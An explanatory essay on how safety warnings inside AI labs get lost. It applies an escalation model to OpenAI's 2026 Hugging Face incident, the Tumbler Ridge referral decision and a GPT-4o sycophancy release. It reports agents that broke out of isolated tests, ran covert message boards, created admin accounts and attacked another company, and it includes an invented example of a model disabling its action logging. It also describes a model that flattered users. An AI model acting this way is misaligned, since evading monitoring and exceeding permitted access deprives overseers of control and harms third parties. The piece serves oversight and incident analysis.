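# Why warnings raised inside AI labs go unanswered, and what changes that

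## How a warning travels inside an AI lab, and where it can stop

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff train a model on large clusters of computers, test what it can do, and then release it to the public or use it inside the company. Much of the testing deliberately looks for danger. For example, a team tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and other people are waiting for its findings.

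Warnings also come from people whose job isn't to look for risks. An engineer repairing a slow program might see a model open a website it shouldn't be able to reach, or someone in accounts payable might wonder why a contractor has access to everything. If they report the concern, they are making a risk claim, which is a statement by a member of staff that something the lab does or has built may cause harm. A commissioned test has a reader before it has a result, but someone who makes a risk claim that nobody asked for has to find one.

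Researchers who study organisations call this kind of speaking up "voice". The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the term in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) for an appeal to a higher authority to change something objectionable. He admitted that the concept was messy, ranging from "faint grumbling to violent protest". *When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015), a review of research on how voice affects organisations, widened the term to include suggestions and people outside the firm, but still required that the speaker want something to change. For an AI lab, voice can be defined as raising a concern or an idea with someone who could act on it. This excludes complaining to a friend who can do nothing about the problem.

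Silence here means knowingly holding back a concern that one could have raised. An engineer who noticed nothing is not silent in this sense, nor is one who noticed something but thought it harmless. Counting the people who say nothing therefore does not measure silence.

### The channels

Much of a lab's daily work happens in a chat program, in channels that range from four people to most of the company. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that everyday discussions of research, products and launches are often the best place to raise safety concerns, because judging them takes a good deal of context. This makes sense, since the people in a channel know the model and can see at once if a result is odd, but none of them has a duty to answer.

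A concern raised with a manager at least reaches a specific person. OpenAI expects its managers to pass concerns on promptly, but a manager may lack the power to act, or may be the one whose deadline the concern threatens. Employees can avoid depending on their manager by emailing the executives directly. Two OpenAI employees did this some months before the company's 2026 security incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

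Labs handle trouble that is happening now with an on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding at any hour to automatic alarms and urgent messages. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, on-call staff looked at an alert and judged that a test could go on, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic lists a similar system among its staff channels, for emergency alerts and responses to incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. A rota suits a fault that occurs at a specific time much better than it suits an engineer's concern that the lab's whole way of testing models will go wrong some day.

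Labs also hold formal reviews before a release or at set intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must ensure that the company carries out the policy. Those two decide, then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect directors. An objection raised during the review therefore reaches the company's leaders, but someone who finds a problem a week later may have to wait for the next review or use another channel.

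The last channels are the hotlines. OpenAI's Integrity Line dates from April 2024, according to the company's announcement of its revised policy (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can use it anonymously at any hour, and the Compliance team that runs it can reply without learning who they are. Anthropic's anonymous channel is narrower. It takes reports that the company may have violated its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy, while suggested safety improvements go to a separate forum. The distinction matters because a researcher with a strange test result has usually not caught anybody breaking a rule, and may not think to take it to a misconduct hotline.

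### Seven steps

Whatever the channel, a claim gets a full answer only if seven things happen, usually in this order:

1. Someone notices a possible danger.
2. That person speaks up.
3. Someone with the authority to act hears of it.
4. A named person takes charge of getting it answered.
5. Somebody assesses it.
6. Somebody decides what to do.
7. Somebody tells the person who spoke up.

Escalation means passing a claim to someone with the authority to act on it. The claim's owner is the named person responsible for making sure it gets an answer. The owner doesn't need to investigate the claim or have the power to decide on it, so a junior project manager can do the job by following up with the people who do. Assessment normally begins with triage, a quick first look that decides how much attention a claim gets and how soon, but not whether it is correct.

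At OpenAI, the Compliance team tracks each safety concern that staff bring to it and reviews it with people who know the subject. It may escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, and it tells the employee when the review is over.

Little has to go wrong for a warning to go unanswered, as an invented example illustrates. A researcher is measuring how well a new model repairs software. In four of 300 runs, the model switches off the program that records its actions and then finishes the repair. The researcher cannot tell whether this is a quirk of the test or something worse. Late on Thursday afternoon, the researcher posts the numbers and a screenshot in a chat channel of 400 people. Three people react with emoji, but nobody replies. By Friday noon, newer messages have pushed the post off the screen.

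The researcher noticed and spoke up immediately, under their own name. It is less clear whether anyone with authority heard. The 400 people in the channel may well include a director who could halt the tests, but that director may not have read the message. The claim certainly had no owner. A thumbs-up can mean "seen", "nice work" or "I'm on it", and it doesn't commit the person who clicked it to anything. Without an owner, it was a matter of luck whether anyone would assess the claim, decide what to do and reply to the researcher.

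Nobody turned the researcher down, either. With no refusal on file and no meeting where someone argued for the wrong decision, even the lab's own managers would have trouble finding the failure later.

Real cases are less orderly than the list. An on-call engineer can hear of a fault, take responsibility for it, check it and shut the system down within ten minutes. A researcher's warning can also stall after a good start, as when a manager asks for a second run of the test and then changes teams. It helps to work out which step failed, because the remedies differ widely. An anonymous hotline may help someone who is afraid to speak, but it would not have helped this researcher, who had already spoken up.

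### Four endings

A manager might instead have replied to the post, "Great catch, let's keep an eye on this," and nobody might have opened the records of the four runs. The researcher would have received a friendly reply, but nobody would have investigated the warning.

Or an engineer repeats the runs on Monday and finds that the recording program crashes whenever the disk is full, regardless of what the model does. The claim was a false alarm, and the engineer gives a reasoned refusal by saying so in the channel and attaching the evidence. It would also be a reasoned refusal if the engineer found the behaviour to be real, judged it tolerable because this model will never run without a second recorder, and explained why. The researcher might disagree strongly. OpenAI warns staff in its policy that people can differ in good faith over safety and that some concerns will not be resolved to the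 employee's complete satisfaction.

Or somebody acts: pauses the tests, repairs the recorder, holds back the release.

A warning can end in four ways: no reply, a reply but no inquiry, an inquiry and a reasoned refusal, or action. Only the first two count as unanswered. Staff whose warnings are refused after an inquiry sometimes feel that nobody listened, and a critic of the lab may count those warnings as ignored. But a lab that acted on every warning would let whoever worries most make its decisions. Whether a particular refusal was right is a separate question, and often harder to settle than whether the warning was answered.

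Some cases fall in between. An engineer may check the four runs, find the full disk and forget to write back. The engineer has investigated the claim, but the researcher who posted it sees only three emoji reactions, cannot tell this from neglect, and will probably hesitate to post again.

Bashshur and Oc drew similar distinctions when they compared how different fields measure voice. They separated having the opportunity to speak, speaking up, being ignored, being acknowledged, and seeing a change made. They also noted that nearly every definition of voice includes the wish to change something, but studies of its effects commonly leave out whether anything changed. A lab needs to distinguish a reasoned refusal from a manager's friendly brush-off, and their scheme would count both as "acknowledged".

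### Judging a response by what people knew

After an accident, the warning that came before it looks obvious because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Suppose the 400-person channel carries fifty worrying posts a year and one of them precedes an accident. The investigator goes straight to that post, whereas the manager had all fifty and didn't know which one would precede an accident.

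A response should therefore be judged by what the people involved knew at the time, or could have found out with little effort. That includes what the message contained, whether a reader could have checked it in an afternoon, and what would have been lost by pausing in the meantime. Anyone who read the researcher's post that Thursday could see four runs in 300 and a screenshot, and repeating the runs would have taken little work. Ignoring the post was a failure even if the cause proves to be a full disk. An engineer who repeated the runs and settled on a convincing but mistaken innocent explanation may have handled the claim well.

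Companies can also use hindsight as an excuse. After its 2026 incident, OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Sabin quoted. Its staff may have been honestly uncertain about those signals, but a company would also write this if its staff should have acted at the time. Only a detailed account of who knew what, and when, can show which was the case.

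### Which cases become known

Outsiders learn of a warning inside a lab when the company publishes an account after a disaster, someone leaks emails to a reporter, or a lawsuit forces the company to hand over its messages. When an engineer raises a concern and it is fixed within a day, it doesn't make the news.

The known cases are a biased sample in several ways. Warnings that came true are over-represented because harm draws attention. Warnings that went unanswered are over-represented too, as are written ones, since a spoken remark leaves no document to leak. Ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong hardly appear, though they would be just as informative about how a lab handles warnings.

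The public cases can establish that warnings stop at a certain step, and often how, but they can't establish what share stop there, because the total number of warnings staff raise is unknown. Suppose staff at one lab raise 1,000 warnings in a year, staff at another raise twenty, and ten go unanswered at each. The failure rate is 1 per cent at the first lab and 50 per cent at the second. If one of the ten at each lab precedes an accident that reaches the newspapers, readers see one ignored warning at each and may well think the labs equally bad. A third lab, where everyone has given up raising warnings, would have no unanswered ones.

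Companies hold some of the missing figures. Anthropic has committed to giving its board quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance with its scaling policy, including unsubstantiated ones. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company will promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. OpenAI's Compliance team has a record of what people bring to it. Neither process would record a warning posted in a 400-person channel unless someone also reported it through that process, so the labs probably do not know their own totals.

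The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It argues that when a company keeps its policy private, outsiders cannot assess whether its internal system deals with risks at all. It also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust the policies that cover them. If so, some of the claims missing from the public record are also missing from the companies' own records, because the people who could have made them did not know where to go.

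## What staff saw before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

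OpenAI's staff came across a message board of this kind more than six weeks before the break-in, and again in June. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly.

### From the first sighting to the break-in

Most of what outsiders know about what staff saw comes from the 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The company had obvious reasons to say little about who knew what. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 states had already asked it to preserve evidence. But that pressure also made it risky to invent anything, and OpenAI had not previously stressed some of the most damaging facts in the report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline compiled from a talk the company gave three weeks before the report, and it includes neither the sighting in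 May nor the alert in June.

In May, the agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an in-house store of software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages and other agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI mentions this in one sentence in the body of its report, and does not identify the team or explain how its members interpreted what they saw.

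On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries one network entrance after another to see which are open. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and add-on programs that could run commands, which were signs that an intruder had gained administrator control. The responders took the system offline, cancelled the agents' login credentials and blocked the weakness that had let them in. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board.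 According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By the next day the agents had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and on 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Another security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had gone about a week without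 knowing that its agents were responsible.

### The two emails

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that the employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the paper that no additional security protocols followed. The Straits Times republished the story.

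The reporters had seen messages, so the evidence of the employees' concern does not rest on memory alone. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker, because it comes from two anonymous sources who may not have known of every measure the company took. It also matters how specific the emails were, because a request to switch on a particular monitor is easier to check and harder to justify ignoring than general unease about testing.

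The employees were right about at least one thing. Before the incident, OpenAI used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report. It did not cover the tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring it had in early 2026 might have done worse, since OpenAI improved it before August, partly with this incident in mind.

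OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the Times. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the story, gives his reply at more length than the English reprints. Pusateri said that OpenAI took every safety report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers reported. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster. None of these remarks addresses the two emails. They are compatible with what the employees described, since the employees had a way to reach the executives and got a reply.

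According to the same account, employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. This would help in judging whether the emails went to the right people, but it is unclear from the reports which executives answered them.

Five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI employees were raising concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Their accounts make it unlikely that the two emails were isolated, but they can't show how often OpenAI handled such concerns properly.

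### Where each warning stopped

The sighting in May, the alert in June and the two emails failed in different ways. The table compares each with the seven steps a warning needs to go through.

| Step | Sighting, late May | Alert, 27 June | Emails to executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | A team did | A monitoring tool did | Two employees did |
| That person speaks up | Not known | The tool raised the alert | Yes |
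| Someone with authority hears | Not the leaders of incident response | On-call staff heard, but those leaders did not learn of the board | Yes |
| A named person takes charge | None known | On-call staff handled it | None known |
| Somebody assesses it | Not known | Yes, but too narrowly | No inquiry reported |
| Somebody decides | Not known | The test went on | The tests went on, to meet the release date |
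| The person who spoke up hears back | Not known | Does not apply | Yes |

The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board on 6 July, about six weeks after the sighting. The team may have posted about it in a channel, told a manager who did nothing, or told nobody.

It is also unclear whether the team thought it had a warning to give. OpenAI says cheating on tests is a common problem in all current frontier models and that it has worked on it for years. Researchers who often see models cheat may have thought an agent asking other agents for a missing file was one more example.

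**The on-call staff interpreted the June alert too narrowly.** It reached the people responsible for responding, and they quickly traced the port sweep to ExploitGym. OpenAI has not published their reasons for letting the test continue. A port sweep normally suggests an intruder, but they likely considered this one innocent because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to try to hack things. If the question was whether an outsider was attacking OpenAI, they answered it correctly. But nobody seems to have pursued the question of whether agents that should have been isolated ought to be writing to one another.

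OpenAI comes close to the same diagnosis in its report. It writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it can take people from several specialist teams. OpenAI needed more than one kind of expertise on 27 June, because a security engineer knows what a port sweep is, but a researcher who studies how models misbehave would be quicker to see why a shared message board matters.

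Someone looked into the alert and made a decision, so it did not go unanswered. But the inquiry was poor, and the people who made its most important finding apparently did not share it with anyone else.

**The executives answered the emails by citing the release date.** The two employees had avoided most of the ways a warning gets lost by putting their concern in writing and sending it to people who could act on it. But the release date had no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough, and in the exchange as the Times reported it, nobody took charge of finding out.

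For a reasoned refusal, the executives would have had to check the monitoring first. Nothing in Pusateri's reported remarks suggests that they did so.

### Testing the hindsight defence date by date

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In the companion post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have, and admitted that "weaknesses" in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident. With the second wording, OpenAI came much closer to admitting a mistake, because "could" means only that an earlier response was possible.

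California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It is harder to judge whether anyone could have foreseen the attack than whether staff should have acted on what they had already seen. Whether they should have acted depends on the date.

The Times reports that the employees sent their emails months before the break-in, so their warnings owed little to hindsight. The emails described a weakness that the employees believed existed at the time. An executive could have had someone spend an afternoon checking whether monitoring software was running on a given test. More monitoring might have slowed the tests, which mattered with a release approaching. But the executives could not weigh that delay against the risk without finding out how large the gap in monitoring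 was.

In late May, agents were getting online from tests that OpenAI had deliberately cut off from the internet. Nobody could have predicted from one agent's activity on a message board that hundreds of agents would attack another company in July, but the team already had reason to tell the security staff that a safeguard had failed. Doing so would have taken a single message.

In the team's defense, OpenAI allowed limited internet access in some of its training and testing, so a forbidden connection may not have stood out. The company also called the connections "disallowed" in August, after a long investigation. The people who saw them in May might have been much less sure what they were.

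The defence is weaker for 27 June, because by then the responders had connected the message board with movement through the company's network. The evening before, agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves in Artifactory. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known this, but checking the list of accounts might well have revealed it. When responders began looking on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account the same day. Stopping the test on 27 June would have delayed some results, but letting it run left the agents with administrator powers for another eight days.

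A fair judgement of the on-call staff also depends on how often they had been getting similar alerts, and OpenAI's report contains no figures on this. Their advice was an understandable mistake if hacking tests set off port-sweep alerts every week and all the earlier ones were harmless, but it is much harder to defend if such alerts were rare.

The leaders of incident response had a better excuse than anyone else on 5 and 6 July. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," Stuckey wrote in an August post that WIRED quoted, adding that the working theory at the time was "wildly different" from what the company knew later. Their staff repaired the broken system and the known hole in it.

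Even so, the responders evidently had some idea where the trouble came from, because they restricted what agents could do on an important internal system just after finding that something had taken it over. Jake Williams, a vice-president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked WIRED why OpenAI wasn't monitoring these tests long before the break-in if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory. The leaders did not know about the message board, though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. That may excuse the leaders if nobody told them, but it doesn't excuse the company, because its staff already knew.

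Knowing about the message board might also have helped security leaders after the break-in. When Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents were OpenAI's. They could have asked on 16 July, after Hugging Face had cut the attackers off but while agents were still at work inside OpenAI's own systems. This is a guess about what people would have done, but it suggests that passing on an observation can be useful even when it is too late to prevent the harm.

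### What remains unexplained

The largest unanswered question is why the people who knew of the message board did not get word to Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. When WIRED asked, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that the company could have responded earlier with the benefit of hindsight, and said that its continuing work would lead to further improvements. The spokesperson did not explain what happened in May.

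Several explanations fit the known facts, and no public evidence favours one over the rest. The team may have thought the behaviour was ordinary cheating. It may have told a manager or another research team, who may not have passed the news on. Each member may have assumed that someone else would report it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The team may have had no clear rule about whom to tell. That would fit with OpenAI's later promise of an escalation protocol and a rule to pause activity when responders can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Or the team may have thought that reporting it would be pointless.

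OpenAI also has not disclosed whether the people who responded to the 5 July alert read the records of the 27 June alert, or who weighed the evidence when it allowed the tests to restart. WIRED noticed that Artifactory failed late on 4 July but OpenAI dates the alert to 5 July. OpenAI has not explained the delay.

The outside investigation doesn't help explain any of this. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May. The period includes the alert in June, but virtually all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

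The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Their work is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

METR disclosed the pressures on its work. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR said it had marked every place where something important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators also acknowledged that worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026)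 quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that such groups get their access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", and reports his view that they want to stay on good terms with the company.

According to METR's report, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. It is unclear when the researchers learned this. If they knew in May, knowledge of the problem was probably widespread well before the break-in, but if they found out while investigating the break-in afterwards, their remark is not evidence of missed warnings.

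A second incident raises the possibility that staff were afraid to speak. OpenAI's agents had also used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known of this for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't cover its executives. The story came out in September, so knowing "for weeks" doesn't establish that these employees knew before July. The alleged pressure also seems to have been about telling people outside the company, so it is poor evidence about why a team would fail to tell its own security department in May.

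The best evidence would be the messages that staff sent one another in May and June, but California has had little success in getting OpenAI's records. In its complaint, the state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI has responded that it is working to address misbehaviour by its models, and that the lawsuit targets a problem "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, a court could order the company to hand over its internal messages.

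## Warnings that were heard and turned down

In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. The company closed the account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police. Six of them died at the town's secondary school.

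This warning reached people with authority, who considered it, turned it down and gave a reason that at least concerned the danger. The executives who received the two emails about monitoring had instead cited a release date. Outsiders will find it hard to judge a refusal like this, because the evidence comes from reporters' unnamed sources, lawsuits and the company's own letters.

### A banned account and no call to the police

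The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives the fullest description of the debate. Over several days, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated review system flagged the posts. Some employees saw a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. A spokeswoman told the paper that the chats did not meet OpenAI's criteria for a referral, which required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

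Some of these employees were presumably doing their jobs, since OpenAI has people review the conversations its software flags, so the warning was not entirely unsolicited. But the case shows what can happen to a warning after it reaches the people who can act on it.

Later accounts differ over who refused. People who were at the school during the shooting filed thirty complaints in a San Francisco federal court on 2 September 2026. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigations team recommended telling the police and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision and denied that political or public relations factors had played any part.

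British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

| Account | What staff advised | Who refused | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, February | Some urged leaders to alert the police | Unnamed leaders | People familiar with the matter, and OpenAI's confirmation that it considered a referral |
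| Complaints, 2 September | Investigators recommended alerting the police | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | The plaintiffs' "information and belief" |
| British Columbia, 21 September | Safety staff recommended contacting the police | Altman and other leaders | Whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated, but not Lehane | The company's own statements |

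The complaints are the most specific accounts but have the weakest stated basis. They are made "on information and belief," a legal phrase for what the plaintiffs think is true but cannot vouch for first-hand. The province's version adds less support than it seems to, because its sources may be the same few people who spoke to the newspaper. Kwon firmly denied the claim about Lehane but, in the remarks Bond quoted, did not say who made the decision or dispute that investigators had recommended a referral.

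Some retellings make it even less clear whether anyone overruled the staff. Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper story, reported that the dozen staff members themselves "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities.

It is reasonably well established that staff disagreed, that some wanted to call the police, and that OpenAI refused because of its threshold. The evidence on who refused is too weak to favour any account.

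### Credible but not imminent

A threshold narrows the question reviewers must answer from whether a person is dangerous to whether their chats meet certain criteria. A threshold is useful because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and without a rule their privacy would depend on which reviewer happened to read their chats. A written rule also lets someone check afterwards whether the reviewers followed it.

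OpenAI's rule required a risk to be both credible and imminent. According to the plaintiffs, the investigators found that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", which doesn't address imminence. The investigators and whoever refused may both have been right, because the threat may have been credible without anything in the chats pointing to an attack soon. The shooting happened eight months later. If this is what happened, staff applied the rule correctly and the rule was at fault.

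An employee in this position could be claiming that the case meets the threshold or that the threshold is wrong. Replying "It doesn't meet our criteria" addresses only the first claim. An employee who thinks the criteria would let a planned shooting through is objecting to the criteria themselves, which the reviewer handling the case may have no power to change.

OpenAI changed its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the changes in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The old criteria therefore probably gave those details a lot of weight. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under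 the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

This is a considerable concession, but it doesn't prove that the staff who refused in June misjudged the evidence they had. O'Leary was writing 16 days after the shooting and two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, when the company could hardly have said it would keep quiet again. A fairer test would be to mix this account with a few hundred others from the same months, give them to reviewers who don't know which is which, and count how many they would refer to the police. O'Leary gave no such figures, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless people the police might visit under the new criteria.

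O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in the outside experts "several months ago", so work on the criteria began before the shooting. If the company had reopened its recent refusals once the criteria changed, someone might have found the June account in time to make a call. O'Leary did not specify in the letter when the new criteria took effect or whether anyone reviewed old cases.

### The case for caution

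OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. These are serious concerns, because police could turn up at the home of a novelist working on a crime story, or of a teenager who has violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them. If users learn that their chats may go to the police, some of those who most need to talk to someone may stop talking.

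The chats may also have been hard to interpret. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If Van Rootselaar was already doing this by June 2025, the chats were harder for the reviewers to judge than they now seem.

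However, the police had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Officers who knew this could have drawn much more from the chats than anyone at the company. People can be less certain when they pass a warning to someone better placed to judge it than when they must judge it themselves. It is unclear whether the police would have prevented the shooting, since they already knew about the guns.

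Banning the account did not address any danger outside ChatGPT, though it may have looked like a sensible compromise between calling the police and doing nothing. It also stopped the company from seeing what the user would have written next on that account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but according to O'Leary, the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

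In April 2026 Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as Fortune reported.

On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, against OpenAI's wishes, except for conversations about making weapons. Readers will then be able to compare the logs with the descriptions given so far, which range from the newspaper's "scenarios" to the Government of British Columbia's (2026) "explicit, flagged threats". To judge the June reviewers fairly, readers will need to separate what Van Rootselaar wrote before the ban from what came later on the second account, which the reviewers could not have seen.

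Who refused cannot be determined from the logs without internal records, and OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has also asked the California court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that British Columbia courts should hear them, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

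### Why "slightly off" lost to the ratings

Two months before the debate over the account, OpenAI turned down a much vaguer warning. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of truth or good advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

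OpenAI explained the decision a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a release, experienced staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. The automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone but released it, which it later called "the wrong call".

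In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) identified the biggest mistake as letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. This could happen because a warning that a model seems "slightly off" doesn't show how serious the fault is, how often it occurs or what an engineer should change. A manager who delays a release because of it can't say when the delay will end. User ratings, by contrast, suggest an obvious rule, which is to release the version that people prefer.

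Ratings are also easier to defend, because anyone can look at them without having to trust a particular tester's taste. If a release goes badly, the manager can point to good ratings, but a manager who blocks a good model on a colleague's hunch has no such evidence. This incentive would exist even if everyone involved wanted a safe model, though OpenAI has not suggested that anyone reasoned this way.

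In this case the ratings were poor evidence of whether the model was sycophantic. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of data, so a model that flattered users would pass it as easily as one that gave good advice. Passing it could therefore do little to answer the testers' doubts.

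None of the automated release tests specifically tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Someone who knew of both the research and the testers' unease might have connected them.

The testers' impression would have been easy to measure. A tester could, for example, have written a hundred messages in which a user proposes a foolish plan, given them to the old and new models, and counted how often each praised the plan. If the new model did so twice as often, the manager would have had a figure to weigh against the ratings. The testers would have had a proper answer to their concern if the test found no difference.

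The original decision may have been defensible. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it has not disclosed how often testers thought an update felt off. If they said so every time and users were happy with every update, ignoring them again was reasonable, but it was much riskier if they rarely complained.

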